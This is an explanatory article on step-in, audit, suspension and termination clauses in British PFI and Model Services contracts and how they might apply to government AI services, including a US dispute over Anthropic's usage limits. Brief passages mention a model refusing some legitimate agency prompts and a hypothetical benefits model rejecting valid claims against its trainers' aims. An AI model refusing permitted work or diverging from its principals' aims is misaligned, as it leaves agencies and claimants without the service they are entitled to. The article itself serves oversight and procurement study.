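# Step-in rights and emergency control clauses in government contracts for AI services

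## What step-in and emergency control clauses are

Step-in and emergency control clauses are terms in a government contract that let the public body buying a service intervene when something goes wrong with it. The mildest let the buyer inspect the supplier's records and systems. Stronger ones let it halt the service, run it temporarily, or end the contract and move the work elsewhere. Such clauses are standard in British contracts for large public services, and governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private firms now have to decide what the equivalent should be for AI.

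The clauses exist because a government that outsources a service remains responsible for it but may no longer have the staff, buildings or machines to provide it. If a prison caterer fails, for example, the ministry must still feed the prisoners that day, though it may no longer own a kitchen or employ a cook. Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) reminds public managers, in its guidance on privately financed projects, that legal compliance and continuity of service remain their concern even when a company does all the daily work. The guidance to the UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2025), a standard form for complex services worth more than about £20 million, goes further and states that all service risk ultimately rests with the buyer.

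### How governments buy services

In ordinary outsourcing, a public body (the "contracting authority") pays a firm to perform a service to agreed standards and pays less when the firm misses them. The firm often subcontracts part of the work, so the authority depends on companies with which it has no contract. Contracts usually address this through flow-down, which requires the main supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. The Model Services Contract, for example, requires the most important subcontracts to include the authority's step-in right.

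The Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which British governments took up in the early 1990s to build and run hospitals, schools and other public buildings, adds borrowed money to this arrangement. The authority signs a contract of 25 to 30 years with a project company, which investors set up solely to hold that contract. According to NISTA, the project company has no direct employees and typically raises 75 to 90 per cent of its finance from senior lenders. It hires other firms to build and maintain the asset. The authority pays a regular charge for a building that is available and properly serviced; if the whole building is out of use, it typically owes nothing for that period. Under a direct agreement, a side contract with the authority and the project company, the lenders receive notice before the authority terminates the main contract. They may also step in themselves to protect their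 loan, so an authority that wants to intervene has to take their rights into account.

A cloud contract gives the authority computing power, storage or software over a network, from data centres the supplier controls. The same machines usually serve many customers at once, so there may be no separate equipment for the authority to take over.

AI service contracts give the authority the use of an AI model, and many of them resemble cloud contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the US government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on the terms the supplier offers everyone. Those terms include a usage policy, which limits what customers may do with the model. Officials can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return.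 Agencies also acquire AI as an add-on to an existing software licence, and they then have to reopen the whole deal to get new terms for the AI. Defence officials have more freedom when they use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. In 2025 they signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which develop some of the most capable general models.

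### The rights, from mildest to most severe

An audit right allows the authority to inspect the supplier's records, premises, systems or tests. Authorities using the Model Services Contract may audit for any reason, without first showing that something is wrong. The housing ministry's version of that contract, MHCLG's *Model Services Contract Core Terms*, includes a somewhat stronger measure. It lets the authority require the supplier to appoint, at the supplier's expense, a "remedial adviser" who works alongside the supplier's staff and recommends changes. The supplier must carry out any reasonable recommendation that the authority has approved. Under both measures, the supplier continues to run the service.

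Suspension is a temporary stop that leaves the contract in force. While it lasts, nobody runs the suspended part of the service for the authority, which has to do without or find a substitute. Several US agencies took steps of this kind after 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. As set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the General Services Administration suspended the company's models on a platform it provides to other agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. (The presidential order behind these steps was permanent, so they were suspensions in form more than in intention.)

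A step-in right allows the authority to perform all or part of the service itself, or through someone else, for a limited time. The authority or its substitute controls the part it has taken over, and the supplier continues to provide the rest. The contract stays in force, and both sides expect the supplier to resume the work at step-out, when the authority hands the service back.

Termination ends the contract. The supplier normally runs the service until the termination date and then has no duty to continue, except as part of an agreed handover. The authority may terminate because the supplier has defaulted, or "for convenience", which requires no fault by the supplier but usually requires the authority to pay set costs.

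Exit is the transfer of the service to a new supplier or back to the authority. If the authority asks, the old supplier keeps providing the service until its successor is ready. Because the transfer depends so much on a company that has lost the work, the Model Services Contract requires the supplier to draw up an exit plan within three months of the contract's start. The UK government still warns buyers that the co-operation they get is likely to depend on why the contract ended.

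This order reflects how severe each measure is for the supplier, and the public may experience the measures differently. A step-in is drastic for the supplier, but patients or passengers might hardly notice it. A suspension is less severe for the supplier but leaves those users without a service.

### Four kinds of emergency

The simplest emergency is bad performance. If a contractor is cleaning a hospital badly, step-in works well because the authority can hire other cleaners and send them in under the same contract. Suspending the service would not help, because the wards would get dirtier. The cause of the failure also matters. If the contractor fails because of *force majeure*, an event outside its control such as a major flood, the contract treats the failure as nobody's fault. MHCLG then bars the authority from using either the remedial adviser or the step-in right for as long as the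 event lasts, even though the wards are just as dirty.

Insolvency calls for a different response, because pressure that might improve a lazy supplier can make a financially weak one fail. The British government learned this from Carillion, a construction and facilities company with around 420 public sector contracts in hospitals, schools, prisons and the armed forces. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018) records that in November 2017 the Cabinet Office proposed to move the company into its highest risk category. Carillion replied that the rating might cause its financial collapse, and the Cabinet Office dropped the proposal. When the company failed in January 2018, the Cabinet Office kept the services going by giving £150 million to the Official Receiver, the public official who winds up failed companies, and telling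 Carillion's staff to come to work as usual.

Step-in would have been a poor fit because hundreds of separate authorities would have needed managers and workers on the same morning, and because step-out depends on the supplier being able to take the service back. The Model Services Contract now requires a separate plan for insolvency, since financial distress alone does not trigger the ordinary disaster recovery arrangements.

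A supplier may also be solvent and competent and still refuse a use that the government wants. Anthropic did this when it declined to lift two limits that barred the US Department of War (the defence department's name since September 2025) from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. An audit would not help, because the usage policy states the limits openly. There may also be no default to justify a step-in. Tillipman points out that a company selling on commercial terms does not have to give the government wider rights of use than it gives other customers. Termination lets the government buy elsewhere, but it does not provide the refused use of that supplier's model. A term on permitted uses that both sides accepted at the start would help, but the supplier may not have been willing to sign one.

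The last kind of emergency is a system that has become dangerous or is found to have always been so. Large language models can produce answers that diverge from the aims of the people who trained them, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that this risk grows when a model acts on its own with little human supervision. If a benefits agency discovers that its model is rejecting valid claims in a pattern nobody intended, suspension is the right response, provided the agency still has staff who can decide claims by hand. Step-in alone would not help, because a new operator running the same model would get the same rejections.

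Governments and suppliers may disagree about what the emergency is. Officials at the Department of War called Anthropic's refusal a security danger and argued that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so. Whether a supplier has such means depends on how it delivers the model.

### What an AI service consists of

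To take over an AI service, an authority needs the model's weights, suitable computers and staff. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They are stored as files that can be copied, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. The largest models run on racks of specialised chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company rather than the firm that trained the model. Staff are needed to keep the system running, guard it against intruders and find the cause when something goes wrong.

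A supplier can update conventional software by sending out a small correction. Anthropic instead has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one, according to evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A deployed copy is static, so it does not wear out, drift or improve by itself.

A provider may add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and can block some of them. These safeguards may matter as much to a public body as the model does. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial version, which had limits meant for the general public, and not Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.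 Nothing in the court's record suggests malice or carelessness.

### Hosted services and government-side deployments

A hosted service runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and customers reach it over a network. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment as "cloud-only" and says that it runs the safeguards itself and can update the classifiers to check that the department keeps to the agreed limits. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the technical design may set the practical limits, since the department can do only what the classifiers allow. When she wrote in March 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract language that determines whether the department could insist that it remove a block on a lawful use.

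In a government-side deployment, a copy of the model runs inside systems that the government or its contractor controls. The Department of War has used Claude Gov this way since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" for a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. By August, the district court in California treated the point as settled. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask of it. The evidence for this came from Anthropic itself, but the government had every reason to contest it and offered nothing in reply. The cloud providers and the department test each new model before use. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the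 tool cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

The provider of a hosted service can switch it off, and the customer can stop using it but cannot keep it running against the provider's will. In a government-side deployment, the customer's side already runs the model, so the provider can withhold only its help and the next version. Often, though, the model is run by a contractor on the government's behalf. The Pentagon used Claude through partner companies, and those companies were the ones that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Like an authority with a PFI hospital, an authority in that position relies every day on firms whose obligations to one another it did not write.

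## How a takeover works under a contract, from trigger to hand-back

The British government has published two detailed step-in clauses for large contracts. HM Treasury wrote one for Private Finance Initiative (PFI) projects, and the Cabinet Office and the Government Legal Department wrote the other for the Model Services Contract. The clauses differ on what justifies a takeover, who pays for it and how it ends. A contract for an AI system would more naturally follow the Model Services Contract, since the Treasury excluded IT projects from its PFI wording. But the PFI clause is older and simpler, and lenders complicate takeovers most in PFI projects.

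### The PFI clause

Clause 29 of HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007) contains the step-in wording for England and Wales. The Treasury told authorities not to alter the clause except in a limited number of large, complex or novel deals. It meant the clause for a serious short-term problem that needs a quick solution and that the authority is better placed than the project company to solve. The authority can always choose whether to step in, and the Treasury advised that no contract should oblige it to do so.

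An authority may act if it reasonably believes that the service requires it to, on either of two grounds: people, property or the environment are in serious danger, or the authority has a statutory duty to fulfil. A hospital trust might rely on the safety ground if the heating failed on a ward in January. A council might rely on its statutory duty if a PFI school could not open, because the law would still require it to provide the children with schooling.

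Poor service alone does not meet this test. If the project company's cleaners leave the offices dusty, the authority can reduce its payments, but it cannot send in its own cleaners under clause 29 unless the dirt creates a serious risk or puts the authority in breach of a duty. The project company need not be at fault, and the Treasury expected some dangers to come from outside the company's work. Neither ground covers national security as such, so the Ministry of Defence normally adds a similar right under the heading "Measures in a Crisis".

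The authority must first give the project company written notice of the action it wishes to take, the reason, the starting date and the time it expects to need. As far as practicable, the notice must also explain how the takeover will affect the company's own duties. Clause 29 sets no minimum interval between the notice and the action, so an authority responding to a gas leak could send the notice and go in within the hour. Under the Treasury's guidance, however, the authority should first give the company the agreed time to fix the problem if the company's own breach caused it. The clause does not include this condition, which leaves some doubt about what the authority should do when the danger is too urgent to allow that time.

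After giving notice, the authority takes the action it described and any further action it reasonably believes is necessary as a consequence. It can do the work itself or bring in another firm. The project company must give "all reasonable assistance" throughout. In a hospital boiler room, that might mean providing keys, drawings, maintenance records and time with an engineer who knows the equipment's faults.

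While the takeover prevents the company from providing part of the service, the company has no duty to provide that part. For example, if the authority takes over the boilers, it cannot penalise the company because the radiators are cold as a result. The company must still provide the rest of the service, and the authority can make deductions for faults in it.

The 2007 clause contains very little on how a step-in ends. The authority estimates in its first notice how long the step-in will last, and the company's relief lasts "for so long as" the action continues. The clause sets no maximum length and requires neither a separate notice of hand-back nor a check that the company is ready to resume. If the company is still in breach afterwards, the authority may move to terminate the contract, subject to the lenders' rights. The Treasury warned authorities against using step-in to bypass the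 termination procedure, which has its own rules on timing and compensation.

People sometimes confuse step-in with a smaller right to make repairs. If the company neglects its maintenance duties, the authority may enter the property, make the repair and recover the cost as a debt, without having to show a serious risk. But it must pay for any material damage it causes, and HM Treasury advised authorities to use this right carefully and to rely on their other remedies where they could.

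In December 2012 the government replaced PFI with a revised model called PF2. HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), issued as a draft, keeps the structure of the older clause and adds an emergency as a third ground for stepping in. An emergency must cause or threaten death, injury, serious disruption to the lives of a number of people, extensive damage to property or contamination of the environment. It must also stop the building or the service from operating normally and require the emergency services. A fire would qualify. A computer failure that stopped a week's benefit payments would disrupt a great many lives but would not require the emergency services, so an authority would have to rely on its statutory duty to make the payments as the ground for stepping in.

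The PF2 draft extends the right to construction work and adds a little detail on how a step-in ends. The authority must tell the company when it has finished and make reasonable efforts to warn it beforehand. The draft also adds to the clause a safeguard that was only guidance in 2007. Where the company is not in breach, the authority must work to the standard of a skilled and experienced operator and compensate the company for its direct losses if it falls short. The Treasury told authorities not to worry much about this promise, reasoning that an authority should honour its bargain with a company that has kept to the contract, and that the termination rules already protect it against a company that has not.

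### The Model Services Contract

The Model Services Contract has been through many versions since 2013, and public bodies use it for systems on which lives may depend. North West Fire Control's *Deed of Contract for Mobilising System Solution* (2025), for a system that sends out fire crews, follows the template, including its step-in rights at clause 28. The Ministry of Defence's *Core Terms* (2025), from a contract with IBM, also use the template.

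The contract's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) contains six triggers for a step-in:

- any event on the contract's list of "Supplier Termination Events";
- a default by the supplier that materially prevents or delays the services, or a material part of them;
- circumstances that the authority considers an emergency, even though the supplier is not in breach;
- advice from a regulatory body that the authority needs to step in;
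- a serious risk to the health or safety of people, to property or to the environment in connection with the services;
- a need to act in order to discharge a statutory duty.

The safety and statutory duty triggers closely follow the PFI clause, and the others go well beyond it. The widest is the reference to termination events, of which there are nineteen. They include the supplier's insolvency, a failure to patch security weaknesses as the contract requires, and conduct that embarrasses the authority or diminishes public trust in it. They also include a change in who controls the supplier, if the authority did not agree to the change and objects within six months. An authority that objected to a new owner could therefore, in principle, take over a service that was running perfectly, though it would still have to find somebody to run it.

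Ordinary bad performance usually takes longer to trigger a step-in. The authority first requires a rectification plan, in which the supplier sets out how it will cure the fault. If the default is material, the supplier has at least 30 working days from the authority's notification to cure it, or longer if it is carrying out an agreed plan in good faith. After that, an uncured default counts as a termination event, which permits a step-in. The authority does not have to wait if the default is already preventing or seriously delaying a material part of the service.

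Using these earlier remedies limits the authority's right to terminate. Under the *Core Terms* (2025), an authority that accepts a rectification plan gives up its right to terminate for that default unless the plan fails or some other termination event occurs. Requiring a remedial adviser suspends the corresponding termination right for 60 working days. Neither provision expressly removes the right to step in, so an authority that has accepted a plan can still take over the service if it gets worse and a trigger applies.

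The step-in notice resembles the PFI one, with some additions. The authority must identify the services it wants to control, name the trigger, and state whether it believes the supplier's default made the step-in necessary and whether it will need to enter the supplier's premises. If it brings in another firm, which may well be a competitor, the supplier can require that firm to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

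During the takeover, the authority has duties that the 2007 PFI clause did not impose. It must record its actions and share information about them with the supplier. It must also co-operate where reasonable so that the supplier can run the remaining services, and act reasonably to limit the supplier's costs. If the supplier can show that the takeover made the remaining services worse or caused it to miss a milestone, it is entitled to an adjustment of the charges.

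Clause 28, however, does not require the supplier to give all reasonable assistance, as the PFI company must. Other parts of the contract may require the supplier to co-operate, but the omission is odd in a form that the government recommends for IT. An outside engineer can usually work out how to run a boiler, but taking control of an unfamiliar computer system is much harder without the people who run it. A customer with the right to "control" the service may still lack the passwords.

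The Model Services Contract sets out the hand-back in far more detail than PFI does. The authority sends a step-out notice that records the action it took and the date it plans to stop. At least 20 working days before that date, the supplier must submit a step-out plan explaining how it will resume the service and meet the contract's standards. The authority may reject the plan, with reasons, and ask for another, but it must not delay its approval unnecessarily. The authority steps out on the planned date only if it is satisfied that the supplier can resume the service.

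This protects the public from a supplier that takes the service back before it is ready, but it makes very short takeovers awkward. The step-out notice has to describe action already taken, and the supplier's plan must then arrive at least 20 working days before hand-back. Read literally, this means an authority that needed control only for a weekend would keep it for about a month, though the parties could presumably agree to a quicker return. The clause also sets no maximum length for a takeover. If the supplier never produces an acceptable plan, the authority can keep running the service, but it will eventually have to consider whether the contract is worth keeping.

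### An emergency without supplier fault

Under the Model Services Contract, the authority can step in during an emergency even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The same is true under PF2 if the event meets its stricter definition of an emergency. The 2007 PFI clause does not require the authority to show fault either, but the emergency must involve a serious risk or a statutory duty.

The Model Services Contract also gives the authority more room to decide what an emergency is. The trigger applies where "the Authority considers that the circumstances constitute an emergency". The contract does not define "emergency", and the trigger does not require the emergency services to be involved. The trigger also omits the word "reasonably", which limits the authority's judgement in both Treasury versions. A supplier could still challenge a decision that made no sense, but would have less wording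 to rely on.

The authority's right to step in has two exceptions. *Force majeure* can block a step-in for as long as it lasts, as it does in MHCLG's version of the contract. The other exception covers failures that the authority itself caused. Suppose a ministry sends its payments contractor a corrupted file, so the contractor cannot pay anyone. If the contractor gives proper notice and can show that it would otherwise have made the payments, the ministry may not use that failure as grounds to step in.

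Both exceptions remove only rights that arise "as a result of" the supplier's failure to perform. After a flood, an authority might argue that it was stepping in because of the danger to the public, and that it would have had the same right even if the supplier had not failed. The supplier would answer that the only danger was its own inability to provide the service, which the contract excuses. The *Core Terms* do not settle this. An authority that expects to need control of a service during a flood would be wise to settle it before signing, because otherwise its only clear right is to terminate once the *force majeure* has lasted more than 90 days.

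### Who pays while the authority is in control

Suppose an authority normally pays £1,000,000 a month for a service. It takes over one part for a month and spends £250,000 running it. The supplier runs everything else properly, so the authority makes no deductions for bad performance.

In a PFI contract, the amount the authority pays the project company during a takeover depends on whether the company was in breach. Suppose the full monthly charge is £1,000,000 and the authority spends £250,000 on the work. If the company was in breach, it receives the full charge less "all the Authority's costs of operation" in taking the action (clause 29(e)). The authority therefore pays the company £750,000 and spends £1,000,000 in total. If the company was not in breach, it receives the full £1,000,000, provided that it helps as required (clause 29(d)), and the authority's total rises to £1,250,000.

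By contrast, clause 28.3.3 of the Model Services Contract lets the authority subtract its costs from the charges whether or not the supplier is at fault.

| Contract | Supplier at fault? | Paid to supplier | Authority's own costs | Authority's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Yes | £750,000 | £250,000 | £1,000,000 |
| PFI | No | £1,000,000 | £250,000 | £1,250,000 |
| Model Services Contract | Yes | £750,000 | £250,000 | £1,000,000 |
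| Model Services Contract | No | £750,000 | £250,000 | £1,000,000 |

A supplier that is not at fault can also recover some extra costs. Suppose the takeover forces it to spend a further £40,000 on helping the authority. Under either contract the authority would repay that sum if it was reasonable, bringing the no-fault total to £1,290,000 under PFI and £1,040,000 under the Model Services Contract. The latter clearly means to allow repayment after an emergency or a regulator's advice, and also after a safety risk or a statutory duty unless the supplier's default was the main cause. (Its list of triggers gives two entries the letter (a), so the cross-references work only if the reader restores the intended lettering.)

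The effect on the supplier also depends on how much it saves. Suppose it would normally have spent £200,000 on the part that the authority took over, and can avoid all of that cost. Under the no-fault PFI rule, it keeps its full income and saves £200,000. Under the Model Services Contract, it loses £250,000 of income and saves £200,000, so an emergency it did not cause leaves it £50,000 worse off. The PFI rule is less generous than it seems, because a project company has to repay its lenders out of the same monthly charge and may still owe its subcontractors for the month.

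HM Treasury justified the PFI rule more simply, saying that an authority acting for reasons outside the contract should keep to the contract's division of risk. The disadvantage is that £250,000 a month depends on who is at fault in this example, so both sides have reason to argue about fault during an emergency. Under the Model Services Contract, the amount in dispute would be £40,000.

None of these formulas expressly prevents the payment from falling below zero. If the authority spent £1,200,000 in a month putting right a supplier's breach, the result would be minus £200,000. The step-in clauses do not state whether the supplier would have to pay the difference, so the authority would have to rely on its other rights of set-off or damages.

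### Why lenders go first in PFI

In PFI, lawyers also use "step-in" to mean taking over a company's place in a contract under a direct agreement, rather than taking over work as the authority does under clause 29. Whoever steps in takes on the rights and at least some of the debts that go with that place. Both the lenders and the authority can step in this way, and the lenders' right usually comes first.

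A bank that lends against an office block can usually sell the block if the borrower stops paying, but HM Treasury explains that PFI lenders typically have no right to sell the hospital or school. They rely on the charges the authority pays over the life of the contract, which stop if the authority terminates it. The project company's bank accounts and its claims against subcontractors will often not cover the loan. Lenders therefore want a chance to rescue the project before the authority terminates the contract. The Treasury was willing to allow this because a successful rescue also spares the public the disruption of a termination.

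Once the authority notifies the lenders' agent that it wants to terminate for the project company's default, the Treasury's wording gives the lenders 120 days during construction, or 90 days once the service is running, to decide what to do. Within 30 days of its notice, the authority must tell them how much the company owes it and which obligations the company has failed to perform, so that they can work out what a rescue would cost. If the company has defaulted on its loan, the lenders can step in without waiting for the authority to threaten termination.

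To step in, the lenders choose a representative, such as one of the banks, a receiver or a company they own, and give the authority about five days' notice. The representative takes on the project company's rights jointly with the company, and the lenders must pay what the company already owes. From then on the authority deals with the representative. Once the service is running, the authority can terminate for new breaches, but not for breaches from before the step-in as long as the representative or the company is making all reasonable efforts to cure them.

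The company collects performance points when its service falls short, and enough points can justify termination. Points collected before the step-in do not count towards termination while the step-in lasts. Otherwise a single new point might end the contract, and no sensible lender would put in new money. The old points count again if the lenders step out and leave the company in place.

The lenders can leave on 30 days' notice, and the project company then continues without them. They can also transfer the whole contract to a new company if the authority approves that company as suitable. Some early PFI deals made lenders accept a degree of liability if they stepped in. The Treasury dropped this requirement because even capped liability might discourage lenders from attempting a rescue.

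An authority can still deal with an immediate danger. The Treasury's notes say that the lenders' priority should not interfere with the authority's rights under clause 29, and advise authorities to preserve their right to enter the property for emergency repairs while the lenders decide what to do. A hospital can therefore deal with a dangerous boiler without waiting 90 days, but it has to wait before it can terminate the contract, and usually before it can take over the company's agreement with the boiler engineers.

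That agreement may matter more to the hospital than the project company does, since the project company typically employs nobody. Authorities therefore sign direct agreements with the main subcontractors too. In one of these, a cleaning firm promises that if it is not paid, it will not end its subcontract until the authority has had time to take the project company's place in it. The lenders sign similar agreements with the same firms.

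Before the main contract ends, the authority can normally use its rights only if the lenders agree, have recovered their loan, have declined or failed to act in time, or have stepped in and out again. Once the main contract ends, the authority can step into the subcontracts, but the lenders keep their claims against the subcontractors for past failures. The Treasury wrote these terms partly to restrain lenders, some of whom had been asking authorities to wait until the whole debt was repaid.

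The Model Services Contract gives the authority more direct rights against subcontractors. According to the UK government's guidance, the most important subcontracts must let the authority enforce them as if it were the supplier, and must let the supplier transfer its rights and obligations to the authority. The supplier needs the authority's written consent to leave these terms out. Even if the supplier has lenders, the standard form does not require the authority to give them time to decide before it uses these rights.

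### Why authorities often do not step in

The PFI Centre of Excellence's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), guidance from a unit within NISTA, warns that authorities often cannot or will not use their direct agreements with service providers. One reason is that an authority that takes the project company's place also takes on the company's debts. For example, if a cleaning firm charges £200,000 a month and has gone unpaid for three months, the authority must pay £600,000 to bring the subcontract up to date, even though it may already have paid the project company for the same cleaning.

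The other reason is the order in which the parties may act. In the guidance's illustrative timetable, the authority issues a termination notice and the lenders have 90 days to consider it. The service provider's notice period, 60 days in the example, stops running while the lenders consider the notice. If they decide against a rescue and the main contract ends, the authority has perhaps 15 days to decide whether to step into the service contracts. If it declines, those contracts should end as well. The authority must then sign new contracts with the same firms, find other firms or do the work itself.

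The 90 days can be the most dangerous part. The guidance warns that service providers may go unpaid after a termination notice because the lenders have taken the cash out of the project company. The cleaners have promised to keep working, and the authority has promised not to step in ahead of the lenders, but neither promise provides money for wages.

Some authorities may therefore prefer to pay the subcontractors directly and leave the project company in place. The Treasury's 2007 wording allows this when a subcontractor has the right to end its contract because of the company's breach, provided the lenders have not taken control of that subcontract. The authority can then deduct the payment from the monthly charge. The PFI Centre of Excellence still urges caution because contracts vary. An authority that pays without a clear right to recover the money may be unable to deduct it when the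 parties calculate termination compensation.

The guidance summarises experience and gives no figures for how often authorities hold back. It also does not show that they avoid the simpler step-in under clause 29, which does not require them to take over anyone's debts. Its warning applies to the minority of PFI projects in distress, which have contractual, personal or financial problems serious enough to raise the risk of early termination. Most of these projects reach a settlement, but the PFI Centre of Excellence expects more disputes as authorities manage their contracts more strictly and as more contracts approach their end, when the parties have to agree on the condition of the buildings.

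### What termination would cost instead

A step-in costs the authority money for as long as it lasts. Under the no-fault PFI terms in the earlier example, a six-month step-in would add £1.5 million to the authority's usual bill. Termination can cost far more, and the amount depends heavily on how the contract ends.

If the authority chooses to end a PFI contract, it generally has to put the company in the position it would have been in had the contract run its full term. According to the PFI Centre of Excellence, it must normally repay the outstanding senior debt and the cost of cancelling any hedging arrangements, such as those fixing the interest rate. It also pays for redundancies, breaking the subcontracts and the investors' lost returns. The same rules usually apply if the authority defaults, most often by failing to pay. The guidance concludes that voluntary termination is rarely good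 value.

Termination for the company's default is usually cheaper. If there are enough buyers, the authority can offer the rest of the contract to the market, and a new provider takes it over. The authority then pays no compensation of its own. If there are not enough buyers, it pays the estimated value of the contract, which depends on the charges still to come, less the cost of repairing the building and running the service. The company's debt is not part of the calculation.

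In a simplified example, a hospital contract has future charges worth £100 million in today's money. Running and maintaining the building for the remaining years will cost £60 million, repairing its defects will cost £15 million, and the company owes its lenders £50 million. If the company defaults and there is no new tender, the authority pays £25 million in compensation and £15 million for the repairs, a total of £40 million. If the termination is voluntary, the authority pays at least £50 million for the debt and still has to pay for the repairs, which brings the total to more than £65 million. Neither total includes the cost of running the hospital.

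On these figures, lenders would receive at most £25 million of compensation on the company's default against a loan of £50 million, so they have every reason to argue that the company was not in default or that the repairs would cost less. If the authority had been making large deductions from the monthly charge, lenders might argue that the authority had no right to make them and had caused the company's insolvency. According to the guidance, such litigation can last several years and cost millions of pounds, even on a small project.

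Winning may not help the authority much if the company is insolvent. If the repairs in the example cost £50 million, the calculation would come to minus £10 million. In theory the company would owe the authority that sum, but an insolvent company is unlikely to pay it. The authority would have to fund the repairs, and could also have to take on staff, hire contractors and maintain the building to the old contract's standard, perhaps at a few weeks' notice. A local council could also lose the central government grant that helped pay for the project.

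For these reasons the guidance treats termination as a last resort. The two sides can also negotiate an end to the contract, which may give the authority control of the building sooner and avoid years in court. The authority has to show that the deal is better value than the alternatives, including a termination that the company opposes.

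## Audit and inspection rights

An authority can demand a rectification plan or step in only if it knows that something has gone wrong. Hospital patients will soon complain about cold radiators, but the supplier may be the only one able to see a fault in a computer system, and it may have reasons not to report it. An audit right lets the authority check for itself. For the right to be usable, the contract has to specify what the authority may inspect, who may carry out the inspection, how much notice the supplier gets, who pays, and what happens if the inspection finds a problem.

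### Audits under the Model Services Contract

The UK government's *Schedule 15 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2025), part of the Model Services Contract, lets the authority carry out audits using its own staff or "Audit Agents", who include its external auditors, the National Audit Office, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and anyone else it formally appoints. The right lasts for the length of the contract and 18 months afterwards, and extends to the most important subcontractors.

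Besides the accounts, the auditors may inspect the computer systems behind the service, check the security of government data, and read the records of how the supplier designed and tested its system. The supplier must give them reasonable access to its sites and equipment, including equipment that also serves other customers, and let them talk to its staff. If the authority suspects fraud or a security breach, it does not have to reveal what it is investigating.

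The authority should try to give 15 working days' notice of an audit but has no duty to do so. It can normally audit the supplier, or any one key subcontractor, no more than twice in a contract year. This limit does not apply if a regulatory body requires the audit or if the authority has reasonable grounds to believe that the supplier has broken the contract.

Each side bears its own costs unless the audit uncovers a material default, in which case the supplier repays the authority's reasonable costs. The rule for overcharging is stricter. If a £60,000 audit finds that the supplier has overcharged by £20,000, the supplier must repay the £20,000 with interest and also cover the £60,000. Read literally, the clause would also make the supplier pay for the audit if the overcharge were only £500, because it does not require the error to be material. If the audit finds that the authority has paid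 too little, the supplier cannot claim the difference.

If an audit finds a default, the authority can require the supplier to correct it as soon as reasonably practicable and, if it is serious enough, to produce a rectification plan. The finding is not in itself a ground for stepping in, but the evidence may establish one, such as a serious risk to safety. The authority can also ask the supplier's internal auditors to carry out the audit and then read their reports. This is cheaper, but it means the supplier's employees are assessing their own employer.

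These terms would cover much of an AI service if the supplier had built the model itself, but often it has not. If a ministry buys a benefits system from an outsourcing firm that uses another company's model, the ministry can audit the model's developer only if the contract treats the developer as a key subcontractor, which the ministry would need to arrange before signing.

### The US defence cloud clause

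The rewrite of US procurement rules in 2025 and 2026 kept the main defence clause on access to cloud services, clause 252.239-7010, "Cloud Computing Services", in its January 2023 wording. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* required contracting officers to use revised technology rules, which include this clause, from 1 February 2026.

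Under paragraph (i)(3), the contractor must give the government access to its data, the staff who work on the contract, and any facility that holds the data. The access is for "audits, investigations, inspections, or other similar activities, as authorized by law or regulation". After a cyber incident, the contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, provide the information or equipment that investigators need. Unlike its British counterpart, the clause sets no notice period, no annual limit and no rule on costs. It also applies further down the supply chain, since the contractor must include it in every subcontract that involves or may involve cloud services.

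The clause gives the government weaker rights over the software itself. The government can see "Government-related data", material the contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. The definition excludes software code and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". For a hosted AI service, the government could therefore probably demand the prompts its officials typed and the answers they received, question the engineers and visit the data centre. It would have little basis for demanding the weights of a model the provider also sells to other customers. It might have a stronger basis if the provider had trained a version specially on government data, but the clause predates such arrangements and does not mention them.

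### Certificates and pooled audits

Individual inspections work badly for a company that serves thousands of customers from the same buildings. If 5,000 customers each inspected a cloud supplier twice a year, the supplier would receive about 27 inspections a day. Each group of visitors would also be a security risk to the other 4,999 customers.

Large cloud suppliers hire an independent auditor and give the results to all their customers. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 confirms that a company has a proper system for managing information security. A SOC 2 report, which follows standards set by the American accountancy profession, describes the supplier's controls. For the fuller version, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. Governments have adopted similar arrangements. The Department of War generally allows its officials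 to buy cloud services only from suppliers that hold a provisional authorisation from the Defense Information Systems Agency, so one assessment can serve many buyers.

The supplier usually selects and pays the certifying auditor and decides which systems the audit covers. A certificate may therefore be accurate and still omit the service that a customer depends on. For instance, a benefits agency cannot learn from a data centre's certificate whether the model running there rejects valid claims.

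In a pooled audit, several customers send one team and share its findings. The customers regain control over what the auditors ask, and the supplier hosts one audit instead of several. The European Banking Authority accepted pooled audits in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, and the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a group of European banks and insurers, audited Google Cloud this way in 2020. EU rules from 2024 allow financial firms to use pooled audits, certificates and suppliers' own audit reports for their important technology services. But a firm must not rely on certificates and reports alone over time, and it must keep the contractual right to carry out its own audit.

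### Oversight of critical suppliers under DORA

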